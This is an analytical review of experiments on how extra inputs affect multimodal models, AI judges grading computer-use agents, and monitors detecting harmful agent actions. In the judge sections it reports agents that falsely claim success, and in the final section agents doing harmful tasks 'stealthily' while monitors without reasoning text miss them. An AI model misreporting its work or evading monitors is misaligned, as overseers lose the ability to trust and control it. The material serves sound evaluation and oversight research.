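An added input can lower accuracy in at least four ways. The model may be bad at reading or using the added input (weak perception). It may use irrelevant material (distraction) or follow an input that supports a wrong answer (conflict). The added length may also make the model worse at handling the rest of its input (excess length). More specific comparisons can distinguish these causes, which a lower score alone cannot do.

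| Cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Weak perception | Give the same facts as text instead of as an image or sound |
| Distraction | Add readable but irrelevant material, and compare it with blank filler of the same size |
| Conflict | Change which answer the input supports, but keep its size and clarity the same |
| Excess length | Add blank filler, and compare it with no addition |

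None of the experiments described here makes all four comparisons, so most of their results are compatible with more than one cause.

### Moving facts from text to images and sound

*Compose and Fuse* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-weight models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters on simple logic puzzles. Each puzzle required combining a fact, such as that Bob is curious, with a rule, such as that curious people are purple. The rules were always in text, but each fact could appear as a sentence, a spoken recording or a small diagram. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each condition, and guessing would score 25%.

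In one test, one fact determined the answer and the rest were distractors. Either all the facts came in one modality, or the decisive fact came in one modality and the distractors came in the others.

| Model | Images only | Sound only | Text only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 60.2% | 72.0% | 94.8% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.3% | 94.3% | 95.5% | 75.2% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 77.6% | 83.7% | 91.2% | 78.7% |
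| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.9% | 48.9% | 96.3% | 59.7% |
| Average | 65.3% | 74.7% | 94.5% | 70.3% |

Every model's mixed score fell between its best and worst single-modality scores. Wang, Hou and colleagues conclude that weaker modalities dilute the signal from text. But some of the gap between mixed and text-only scores would exist without dilution, because the decisive fact was sometimes in an image or a recording, which these models use less well. If the decisive fact appeared equally often in each modality, the average mixed score without any harm from mixing would be about 78%, the mean of the three single-modality averages. Weak perception would then account for about 16 of the 24 points lost relative to text, and mixing for about 8.

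"Perception" has to be understood broadly here. Three of the models were nearly always right when asked only to identify the facts. They made mistakes when they had to identify the facts and reason from them in one pass, and did much better when they wrote out all the facts before reasoning.

This test moved facts out of text, whereas a developer who adds screenshots to a judge's input usually keeps the text. Another of the study's tests, which is closer to that situation, compared giving the decisive fact in text alone with giving the same fact in all three modalities. Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o changed by less than a point, but Baichuan-Omni fell from 95.9% to 84.8% and Phi-4 from 96.6% to 84.1%, even though all the added input was true and relevant. Input length probably doesn't explain the drops either, because all four models did slightly better than with text alone when the three modalities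 held three different facts, each sufficient for the answer.

Scores fell most when a model needed three facts and each was in a different modality. The average score was 52.0%, compared with 73.2% when all three facts were in images and 94.6% when they were in text. Each model scored lower than it did in its weakest single modality, so weak perception alone cannot explain the drop. A judge has to combine modalities in this way when a screenshot shows the date an agent booked and only the text gives the date the user wanted.

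When each modality supported a different answer, Baichuan-Omni followed the image 49% of the time and the text 34%, although it was much more accurate with text. So when modalities conflict, a model may rely most on the one it uses least accurately.

### Removing or damaging an image

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams*, Cui, Yao and colleagues (2025) report that removing an image sometimes improves accuracy. Their benchmark has 473 multiple-choice questions from US chemistry competitions, each with a diagram, chart or other image. They removed the images for five models, and the only gain they specify is 2.4 percentage points, for the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the local exams.

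That gain amounts to about five questions. With the image, the model answered only 31% correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25%, so removing the image could not lower its score much. The model also scored slightly higher when the experimenters removed the answer options. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that images hurt small models. It is good evidence that more capable models need the images, since without them o4-mini lost 35.8 points on the local exams and 41.3 on the national ones, and GPT-5-nano lost 33.3 and 40.9.

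A damaged image might do more harm than a missing one, because a model may still rely on it. *Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models and 273 questions that each came with text, sound and a picture or video. The paper reports that every model did worse with damaged images than with no images, and worse with damaged sound than with no sound, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Damaged text was still better than no text, by 2.0 to 6.6 points.

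The study's other figures cast doubt on the result for images. Nine of the 14 models were more accurate with even the most harmful type of image damage than with no image. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, for example, scored 58.1% without images and at least 70.4% with each type of heavy damage. The two sets of figures may come from different selections of damaged images, but it is still unclear whether a damaged image is worse than none.

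Kang and colleagues also inserted unrelated but undamaged sound, images or text, and accuracy fell by 13.1 points. This is the most direct evidence of distraction in these experiments, and it resembles the finding in the human interview study that random answers made predictions worse. However, the insertions also made the input longer, so isolating distraction would require subtracting the effect of equally long blank material.

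### One set of charts helps, three sets hurt

Larger models also lose accuracy. In *Seeing Is Not Deciding*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked nine commercial and open-weight models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Flash, to act as a company's chief executive in 50 scenarios. Each model received a written report, either alone or with panels of charts on finance, growth and operations. One task was to reallocate a budget among the company's units without breaking numerical limits. Another was to forecast risks and name an early sign of each. A program scored the answers from 0 to 1 against reference answers and rules.

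The table gives averages over the nine models, calculated from their individual scores.

| Input | Budget allocation | Risk forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 0.663 | 0.451 |
| Report + finance charts | 0.704 | 0.558 |
| Report + growth charts | 0.702 | 0.498 |
| Report + operations charts | 0.702 | 0.530 |
| Report + all three | 0.585 | 0.693 |

On the allocation task, adding any one panel to the report raised the average score by about 0.04, but adding all three lowered it by almost 0.08. All nine models scored lower with the full input than with the report alone. Dai and colleagues give a gain of 0.052 for the best single panel, but they chose that panel for each model after seeing the scores. The averages for each panel avoid that selection and support the same conclusion.

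On the forecasting task, eight of the nine models did better with all three panels than with any one panel alone. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which did about as well with all three panels as with none. The charts therefore contained useful information that most models could extract. The allocation plans cited more evidence with all three panels than with the best single panel (4.1 items instead of 2.6), but their score for respecting the numerical limits fell from 0.89 to 0.72.

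Dai and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the three panels hurt the allocation score by making the input too long. A single panel also lengthens the input, but it improved the score. The same three panels also helped on the forecasting task.

Neither reason rules out length as the cause. The harm might begin only with the second or third panel, and in forecasting the charts may have provided enough information to outweigh it. GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.74 to 0.80 on allocation with one panel, 0.68 to 0.72 with two and 0.645 with three. This steady decline could come from length or from too many figures to consider. An experimenter could separate the two by keeping one real panel and replacing the other two with blank images of the same size.

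Another control helps separate the effect of the numbers from that of the images. The researchers wrote out the main values from all three panels as text and left out the charts. This lowered the allocation score by 0.046, 60% of the loss with the charts. **Most of the harm therefore came from the additional numbers**, so converting the charts to text would have prevented less than half of it.

The loss was 0.03 even in scenarios where the evidence agreed, but conflict increased it to 0.12 where legitimate priorities competed and to 0.10 where some cues were deliberately misleading.

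The main scores come from one run per model and scenario, but the loss also appeared in three repeat runs on a subset, where it ranged from 0.064 to 0.108. The reference answers have weaker support. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the 50 allocation scenarios and agreed in 13 on which units should gain or lose money. Human evaluators who did not know which of GPT-5.4 mini's plans had used charts preferred the plans with charts in 41% of cases, so they agreed only mildly with the program that the charts did harm.

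### How many past images an agent should keep

The number of images matters especially for agents that act over many steps, because each step can add another screenshot. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use*, tested an agent that ran on Claude Opus 5 and normally kept its three latest screenshots. It scored 83.19 points on 93 desktop tasks that involved several applications. A version that kept only the latest screenshot scored 77.08, and one that kept every screenshot scored 78.08.

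Judging by these figures, three screenshots seem to work best, plausibly because an agent that copies a value from a spreadsheet into a document needs a recent view of both windows, while a full history contains many outdated screens. However, the two lower-scoring versions also lacked five other aids, including a count of the remaining actions and a repeated briefing on the task. The researchers acknowledge that these omissions could explain some or all of the difference in scores.

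Only two versions differ solely in the number of screenshots kept: one keeps a single screenshot and the other keeps all of them. Their results differ by one point, with a single run of each, and the researchers consider differences of one or two tasks normal variation. The experiment therefore does not show that keeping three screenshots is better than keeping one, or that keeping the full history does harm.

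In *HumanCLAW*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied only the number of images given to the model. Gemma-4-31B steered a simulated human body through houses to find an object and, in about half the episodes, to sit on it. At each step it received one or more camera images and a written history of its last ten steps. The table gives input size in tokens, the small units into which a model divides text and images.

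| Camera images | Reached the target | Sat on the target | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 18.9% | 4,676 |
| 2 | 31% | 9.4% | 5,234 |
| 5 | 28% | 7.5% | 6,335 |
| 10 | 13% | 3.8% | 7,685 |

The percentages for sitting correspond to about 10, 5, 4 and 2 successes, so the drop from one image to two could easily be chance. The rates for reaching the target come from 100 episodes each, and the fall from 27 successes to 13 is less likely to be chance, although each setting was run only once.

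Another part of the experiment suggests that length alone did not cause this fall. With one image and a written history of 100 steps, the input was 12,904 tokens, much longer than with ten images, but the agent still reached the target in 26% of episodes. Something about the older images probably caused the fall. The model may, for instance, have confused an earlier view with the current one, but the experiment did not test this.

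A judge may need more history than an agent because it has to check what happened throughout the run as well as the final state. The best number of images for an agent may therefore not be right for a judge, and the ablations on judges are a better guide.

### How training can cause the loss

Researchers found similar drops in accuracy in smaller networks before today's large multimodal models. In *What Makes Training Multi-Modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2020) trained networks to recognise human actions in video clips. A network that used only the pictures was right 72.6% of the time, while one trained on both pictures and sound was right 71.4%. The joint network could have matched the picture-only network by ignoring the sound, so the drop came from how it learned.

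The explanation they gave was *overfitting*, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold for new ones. Joint networks have more parameters and so overfit more easily. The modalities also overfit at different rates, which means that a single training schedule cannot suit them all. By the time the network has learned what it can from the pictures, it may already have begun to memorise the sound. The researchers measured this over a stretch of training with the ratio

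overfitting-to-generalisation ratio = |ΔO / ΔG|

ΔO is the increase in the gap between the network's error on new examples and its error on training examples, and ΔG is the decrease in its error on new examples. A high ratio of ΔO to ΔG means the network is mostly memorising. When the researchers gave less weight during training to modalities that overfitted quickly, the joint network outperformed the one that used only pictures.

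A joint network can also learn too little from one modality. Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, proved for a simplified network that the modalities compete during training. The network's random starting weights suit some modalities better than others, and it learns from those first. Once those modalities are enough to fit the training examples, little error remains to drive learning from the rest. The network can therefore learn a modality poorly that it would have learned well if trained on that modality alone.

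Neither result applies directly to large pretrained models, which developers usually train on a great deal of text before adding images or sound. Wang, Hou and colleagues suggest that this later training mostly teaches a model to match images and sound with text and does little to teach it to reason from several modalities at once. They did not test this by training models differently.

The experimenters also examined the trained models' *attention*, which determines how much a model draws on each part of its input. A simple classifier given only the attention patterns could always identify which modality a fact came from, but it was much less reliable at distinguishing relevant facts from distractors. Spreading attention more evenly in the first four layers of the network improved accuracy, while the same change in later layers had little effect. At least some of the harm in these small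 models therefore arises early in processing, when they first combine the modalities.

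## Tests of AI judges that grade computer-use agents

In an ablation published by Lù and colleagues in 2025, the added input channels appear, from the reported figures, to have mostly changed how readily the judge graded an agent's attempt as successful, although the paper concluded that extra input distracts AI judges. In newer tests, some judges did better with selected evidence than with all of it, and others did worse.

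### An ablation with screenshots and accessibility trees

Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on 351 tasks. Six experts labelled the runs, recording whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. Some runs had two annotators, who agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The researchers then compared 12 AI judges' verdicts with the experts' labels on 1,106 of the runs.

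The judge in the ablation was GPT-4o mini. It always received the user's request and, for each step, the page address and the agent's action and reasoning text. The experimenters added the accessibility tree of the final page, a screenshot of that page, both, or neither. The table gives the results for each added input as percentages.

| Measure | Neither | Tree | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
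| Success: precision | 60.7 | 61.5 | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| Success: recall | 73.9 | 86.1 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Success: F1 | 66.7 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 70.6 |
| Side effects: precision | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Side effects: recall | 76.4 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Side effects: F1 | 13.2 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 10.8 |
| Repetition: precision | 78.1 | 78.6 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| Repetition: recall | 59.1 | 46.4 | 18.5 | 16.8 |
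| Repetition: F1 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 30.8 | 28.4 |

Precision on success was lower with both inputs than with the screenshot alone. Lù and colleagues concluded from this that more information "distracts rather than assists the judge".

The difference in precision is only 2.4 points, with no confidence intervals reported. The judge accepted between 358 and 413 runs in each condition, so each precision figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points. A paired test could detect a smaller difference because every condition used the same runs. However, F1 on success was almost identical (70.6 and 70.8).

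Precision also depends on how readily a judge accepts runs. The experts labeled about 295 of the 1,106 runs as successes and 811 as failures. I used these totals to calculate the counts behind the success figures, as well as discrimination (d′) and the threshold for accepting a run (c).

| Added input | Good runs accepted (of 295) | Bad runs accepted (of 811) | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
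| Neither | 218 | 141 | 78.3% | 1.58 | 0.15 |
| Tree | 254 | 159 | 83.2% | 1.94 | −0.11 |
| Screenshot | 231 | 127 | 81.3% | 1.79 | 0.11 |
| Both | 241 | 147 | 81.8% | 1.81 | 0.00 |

When the judge already had the screenshot, adding the tree led it to accept 10 more good runs and 20 more bad ones, while its discrimination stayed practically the same. **The drop in precision when judging success therefore reflects a more lenient judge rather than one less able to tell good runs from bad.** Adding the screenshot to the tree gives stronger evidence of distraction, since it lowered d′ from 1.94 to 1.81 and balanced accuracy by 1.4 points. But relative to the likely error, that loss is about as small as the difference in precision.

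The results for repetition look much worse, with F1 falling from 67.3 with neither input to 28.4 with both. About 584 of the runs contained a loop. The judge flagged 442 runs with neither input and only 106 with both, though a larger share of those 106 flags were correct. Discrimination (d′) stayed between 0.98 and 1.22 in all four conditions, while the threshold (c) rose from 0.33 to 1.56. The screenshot made the judge much less likely to report a loop, but there is little sign that it made the judge worse at recognising one. This estimate is rough because the judge made only eight false alarms with both inputs, and a few more or fewer would noticeably change d′.

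A user relying on the judge's verdicts would still miss most of the loops. The judge returned only yes or no, so the user could not catch more of them by changing a threshold and would have to change the instructions or the model.

GPT-4o mini was little or no better than chance at detecting side effects in every condition. About 6.5% of the runs had side effects, so flagging runs at random would give a precision of 6.5%, and the judge's precision was 6.5% to 7.2%. Its recall dropped from 76.4% to 31.9% with the screenshot only because it flagged fewer runs of every kind.

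The under-reporting of loops may also be specific to this small model. Lù and colleagues tested three larger models with the tree or the screenshot, but not both. F1 on repetition was 88.4 with the tree and 87.8 with the screenshot for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 87.9 and 86.9 for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-VL's F1 dropped more, from 79.6 to 74.7, but far less than GPT-4o mini's, which fell from 58.3 to 30.8. On success, all four models had higher recall and a slightly higher F1 with the tree.

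### Judges that believe the agent

The ablation never removed the agent's reasoning text, so it cannot show whether that text helps or harms judgment. But Lù and colleagues examined mistakes by a GPT-4o judge, and in several the judge repeated the agent's false account.

In one case, the user asked for the product page of the item in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second item in the first row, but its reasoning described that item, an energy drink, as the one requested. The judge had no screenshot and accepted the run. In another case, an agent tried several times to filter a list by an ID, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge's explanation also said the agent had applied the filter.

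Other mistakes had different causes. An agent that was supposed to buy cereal just put it in the basket and told the user only that it had found the product. The judge still described a purchase. Another agent found the driving time the user had asked for, then reported that the task was impossible. The judge could see the time in the screenshot and accepted the run, overlooking that the agent had never given it to the user.

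These are individual examples, and Lù and colleagues do not report how common each kind is. The energy drink case supports adding a channel, since a screenshot could have exposed the mistake. In the ablation, adding a screenshot to the actions and reasoning reduced the number of failed runs accepted from 141 to 127.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that judges' false positives rose when only the agent's reasoning text was changed. One way to limit this is to restrict what counts as evidence. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026) first lists what the screenshots show, then ignores the agent's thoughts unless the screenshots show the same information.

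An action log can also mislead a judge. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of desktop tasks that involve several programs, compared a judge with human annotators on 518 intermediate goals. They agreed closely overall, but the judge gave false positives when an action seemed successful in the log and another window hid the result. It gave false negatives when the agent reached a goal and another window then covered the evidence. A judge that ignored the log would avoid the first error but could still make the second.

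The human labels may share some of these weaknesses. The annotators for Lù and colleagues read the agent's reasoning, and so did the annotators who labelled the phone-agent runs for Wang and colleagues. If persuasive reasoning misled both the annotators and the judge, the measured harm from reasoning text would be lower than the actual harm.

### Newer models and the accessibility tree

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2025 ablation exactly with models released in 2026. The closest test, by Wang and colleagues, used GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, both from 2025. Neither the tree nor the reasoning text lowered accuracy by more than 0.4 points, so these two channels do not seem to make newer judges much less accurate.

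A second comparison in the same study looks less favourable to the tree. One judge, which the researchers adapted from an existing benchmark, receives the final screenshot and its tree. Their own simple judge, which receives only the final screenshot, was more accurate with all four models they tried.

| Model | Simple judge, final screenshot | Adapted judge, final screenshot + tree |
|---|---|---|
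| GPT-5-mini | 83.8% | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.5% | 83.8% |
| GLM-4.6V | 82.7% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.5% | 78.4% |

The tree may not have caused these differences. The two judges had different instructions, and the simple judge's standard prompt also lists the agent's actions. When Wang and colleagues added trees to the simple judge and changed nothing else, they found no loss of this size.

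Giving the simple judge 48 small screenshots instead of one raised its accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model. This fits the errors in runs that at least four of five judge designs got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, there were 48 such runs, and in 30 of them the judges marked a successful run as a failure. The most common cause was relying on the final screenshot and missing evidence from earlier in the run.

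Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the opposite problem. Of its 78 shared errors, 71 were failures that the judges accepted, usually because they overlooked a condition in the request or treated a partly finished task as complete. A channel that makes judges more lenient could therefore improve GPT-5-mini's balance of errors and worsen Qwen's.

### Seeing everything or choosing what to inspect

*AgentHorizon*, published in October 2026, tests judges on much longer records. Its 1,373 tasks have a median of 121 steps, and many of the judges received up to 300 screenshots in one prompt.

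The recordings come from people, not agents. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions that differed in one important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out both. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other one, though all the work in it still looks competent and complete. In one failure, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports the design as requested.

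This design prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting anything that looks finished. In a test on 524 tasks, the judge accepted nearly every recording when it wasn't given the instruction, and its balanced accuracy was 49.0%, about the same as guessing. The recordings contain no reasoning text, so the labels don't depend on how convincing an agent's account is, but the benchmark also can't show whether reasoning text misleads judges.

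The experimenters tested eight models both as direct judges, which received the whole record in one prompt, and as agentic judges, which used tools to open the files and images they selected. The table gives results for five of the models on the 528 hardest tasks, with d′ calculated from the shares of successes accepted and failures rejected.

| Model | Direct: balanced accuracy | Direct: d′ | Agentic: balanced accuracy | Agentic: d′ |
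|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 1.03 | 80.9% | 1.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 1.55 | 77.7% | 1.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 1.01 | 69.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 1.83 | 70.4% | 1.08 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 1.51 | 64.6% | 0.80 |

The other three models scored between 46.5% and 60.1%, whichever way they received the evidence.

The agentic version of GPT-5.5, which could choose what to inspect, was much better than the direct version at telling successes from failures, and its threshold for accepting a success stayed the same. GPT-5.4 mini gained 2.7 points only because it became stricter. Both Qwen models got worse at telling successes from failures. The direct version of Qwen 3.6 27B accepted 93.8% of successes and rejected 61.5% of failures. The agentic version accepted 75.3% of successes and rejected 65.4% of failures.

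GPT-5.5's result could reflect the number of screenshots or other differences between the direct and agentic judges. Hundreds of screenshots may have overwhelmed the direct judge, whereas the agentic judge chose which images to open and averaged only about 12 per recording. The direct judge's screenshots were also shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, small enough to make some text hard to read, while the agentic judge worked from the stored files and could return to an image after forming a suspicion. The agentic judge's tools also came with their own instructions and ways of managing long inputs. *AgentHorizon* acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate any one of these factors.

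The choice of tool software can affect a judge's score more than the choice between direct and agentic judging. As an agentic judge, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6%, 70.4% and 51.2% with three different programs, a range of about 20 points. With the program in the table, it scored 7 points lower than it did as a direct judge.

The direct inputs also differed between models, because the experimenters combined every four screenshots into one image for Qwen and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for GPT-5.5. Missing and malformed answers counted as errors, so a judge that failed to answer on the longest records would seem worse at judging both successes and failures.

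The set of hardest tasks may have put the agentic Qwen judges at a disadvantage, because the experimenters chose tasks on which three open-weight models, including an earlier Qwen model, had often failed as agentic judges. On the easier tasks, the gap was much smaller, with Qwen 3.6 27B scoring 96.0% as a direct judge and 93.6% as an agentic one. GPT-5.5 still did better with tools on the easier tasks, scoring 92.6% as an agentic judge and 84.4% as a direct one.

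When judges could choose how many images to open, the two Gemma 4 models opened about one per recording, the minimum their instructions required, and both scored below 50%. Opening more images did not ensure a high score. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both opened about eight per recording, but Haiku scored 52.2% and Opus scored 76.0%.

The test on 524 tasks included two other reduced inputs. The instruction and action log without any screenshots gave 57.7% balanced accuracy, and the instruction and final screenshot without the log gave 49.1%. On Wang and colleagues' phone tasks, judges given only the final screenshot were right more than 80% of the time. An added channel can help much more when the final screen doesn't reveal the mistake, as in many of these desktop recordings.

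### Comparing each faulty run with a clean one

Experiments that measure only how many faults a judge catches can overstate how much the judge uses its evidence. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) corrects for this by asking whether the judge would have flagged the same run without the fault.

The test uses a simulated customer-support desk and contains only text. A script first handles each request correctly. A program then changes one step to introduce a fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer is eligible. There are 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones. A positive verdict means the judge flagged a fault, the reverse of the usual convention for judges of success.

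With *F* equal to 1 for a flagged run and 0 otherwise, paired discrimination is

Δ = average of [F(faulty run) − F(the clean run it came from)]

A judge that flags every faulty run and no clean ones scores 1. A judge that flags everything scores 0.

| Judge | Faults flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, request and final reply only | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, every step | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
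| Llama 3.1 8B, every step | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

The Llama judge caught the most faults but could not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. The judge that read only the reply also did worse than its 61.3% suggests. Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge received the same input as for the clean run. It still flagged 34% to 76% of those faults, depending on the kind, because it tended to flag certain requests whether or not the run was faulty. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund.

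This is also why subtracting the overall rate on clean runs isn't enough. That would give the reply-only judge a score of 0.28 instead of 0.16, because the faults were concentrated in the kinds of request it flagged more often even on clean runs. When Mohammadi reran essentially the same test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the judge's catch rates on the four unchanged kinds fell to between 20% and 26%, but its discrimination on them was zero both times. In an ablation that measured only faults caught, such a shift could have looked like the effect of a channel.

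The judge that read every step also had different instructions, so Mohammadi varied the input and the instructions separately. The table gives Δ for the faults that did not change the reply.

| Input | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0 | About 0 |
| Every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

Instructions could not make up for missing evidence, but they affected how fully the judge used the evidence it had. Adding the steps made no measurable difference for faults that changed the reply.

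One of those faults resembles the false accounts that Lù and colleagues found. The program added an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. The judge that checked each step had the information it needed to notice this, yet its Δ was only +0.18. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs combined. In 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the false sentence and accepted it. A judge with an independent record of what happened can therefore still fail to check the agent's statements against it.

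The advantage of seeing the steps was also less clear on runs by a real agent. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B handle 60 requests, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the runs. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of those 13 and 18 of the other 47, while the step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. Both judges had a d′ of about 1.3, so on this small sample the step-checking judge differed mainly in flagging runs less readily. The comparison is also rough because the checker could not detect two kinds of fault, one of which was invented promises.

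### Changing the outcome of a simulated run

The same pairing works with images. In *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used simple simulated worlds in which an agent moves around a grid, picks up keys and opens doors. They took a successful run, changed the world, for example by moving the goal, and replayed the same actions so that the agent failed. They also made a version that hid early evidence, such as the key before the agent picked it up, but still ended in success. Because the simulator determines the outcome, no human has to decide whether a run succeeded.

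A judge gets a pair right only if it accepts the success and rejects the matching failure. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, and giving the same answer every time would get none. On 432 pairs, GPT-5.4 got 32.2% right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8.8%. Claude's low score came largely from rejecting too many successes. In a smaller test of 12 pairs, it rejected 11 of the 12 failures but accepted only 3 of the 12 successes.

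Consistency alone would have been a poor measure of these judges' accuracy. In another test, the experimenters showed the same frames either as one combined picture or as separate pictures. GPT-5.4 always gave the same verdict in both formats, but it accepted only 1 of the 18 successful runs in each. GPT-4o accepted 28% of the successful runs with the combined picture and 78% with separate pictures. The prompts were also worded differently for the two formats, so the layout may not explain the whole change.

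Zhang and colleagues also directly tested the effect of adding a channel, using two 2026 models as judges. The judges received images of the run, a written list of facts about it from the simulator, or both. They had to work out the goal from a separate successful example. The table gives the share of 98 pairs that each judge got right.

| Model | Images | Written facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
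| GPT-5.4 | 46.9% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.2% | 92.9% | 99.0% |

Adding written facts to images helped both judges greatly. Adding images to written facts helped Gemini get six more pairs right but left GPT-5.4's total unchanged. On a stricter score that also required naming the kind of task and the goal correctly, adding images to the facts raised Gemini from 89.5% to 92.9% but lowered GPT-5.4 from 82.0% to 76.5%. The images may have slightly distracted GPT-5.4.

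These results favour text partly because the simulator's facts were accurate and described exactly what mattered. A real accessibility tree can omit an unlabelled button or the contents of an image, and an agent's own description can be false. The worlds were also few and simple. GPT-5.4's gain from the written facts is clear if we treat the 98 pairs as independent, but not if we account for differences among the nine kinds of world.

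## Tests of monitors that look for harmful actions

A judge that grades an agent usually reads finished runs, many of which are failures. Nearly all the runs a monitor reads are harmless, and in the few harmful ones, the harm may occur in a single step. A monitor may also need to catch the harm before it is done. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automatic safeguards or human review, but neither can undo a payment that has already gone through.

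A monitor that must rule on an action before the agent carries it out also has less evidence than a judge. No screenshot of the result exists yet, so the monitor has only the proposed action, the record up to that point and whatever the agent wrote about its plans. Reasoning text may therefore be more useful to a monitor than to a judge.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is harmful, and that an added channel raises a monitor's recall from 80% to 85% and its false alarm rate from 1% to 2%. In 100,000 runs, the results are:

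| | Without the channel | With the channel |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs flagged (of 100) | 80 | 85 |
| Harmless runs flagged (of 99,900) | 999 | 1,998 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7.4% | 4.1% |

With the extra channel, the monitor catches five more harmful runs but raises 999 more false alarms, or about 200 for each extra catch. This could still be worthwhile if missing a harmful run is worse than doing 200 extra reviews, and if reviewers stay as careful with twice as many alarms.

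But the developer may not need the channel to get this result. The monitor's discrimination (d′) is 3.17 without the channel and 3.09 with it. If scores are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, lowering the threshold of the monitor without the channel until it flagged 2% of harmless runs would raise its recall to about 87%.

Some common measures would not show the problem, because they give harmful and harmless cases equal importance, however rare one of them is. With the added channel, balanced accuracy rises from 89.5% to 91.5%. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* multiplies the share of harmful cases flagged by the share of harmless cases passed, and that product rises from 0.79 to 0.83.

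A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps will raise at least one false alarm in 4.9% of harmless 50-step runs, if its errors are independent. One response is to check alarms before they reach a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several automated layers, including probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the run and an agent that investigates. The first layer can therefore raise more false alarms than a human team could handle.

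### Monitors with and without reasoning text

*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, published in August 2025, tested monitors on 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall. Nine agents attempted the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, so there were no screenshots. The monitors were Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. They received either the agent's actions alone or the actions along with the task instruction and the agent's reasoning.

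With all three inputs, most monitors caught 65% to 85% of the harmful tasks, and the average was 77%. The same monitors caught 83% to 100% of simpler harmful requests, such as writing fake news. The gap is probably partly because individual steps of a longer task can look ordinary. In one example, an agent copied images into another folder, which could have been a backup, but its reasoning described the transfer as stealthy. The monitor that saw both the commands and the reasoning flagged the run, while the one that saw only the commands did not.

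Without the instruction and the reasoning, the average detection rate fell from 77% to 65%. The paper attributes this drop to the missing reasoning, but the missing instruction may also have contributed, because many of the instructions made the harmful purpose obvious.

The two averages also cover different runs, because the actions-only figures exclude tasks that an agent refused immediately. Those runs contained no actions to judge. The table gives the number of excluded tasks, calculated from the published percentages, and the detection rates averaged over the four monitors.

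| Agent | Tasks left out of the actions-only rate | Actions, instruction and reasoning | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 76% | 73% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1 | 65% | 69% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 77% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 83% | 57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 82% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 76% | 64% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 78% | 61% |
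| GPT-5 | 29 | 73% | 55% |

For the three agents that almost never refused, the average fell only from 74% to 72%. For the other six, it fell from 78% to 62%. A run in which the agent refuses a harmful instruction may be easy to flag, and such runs count only towards the higher figure. It is also possible that the agents that refuse more often write more revealing reasoning when they do comply. **The cleanest comparisons suggest that reasoning text and the instruction together added much less than the 12-point average.**

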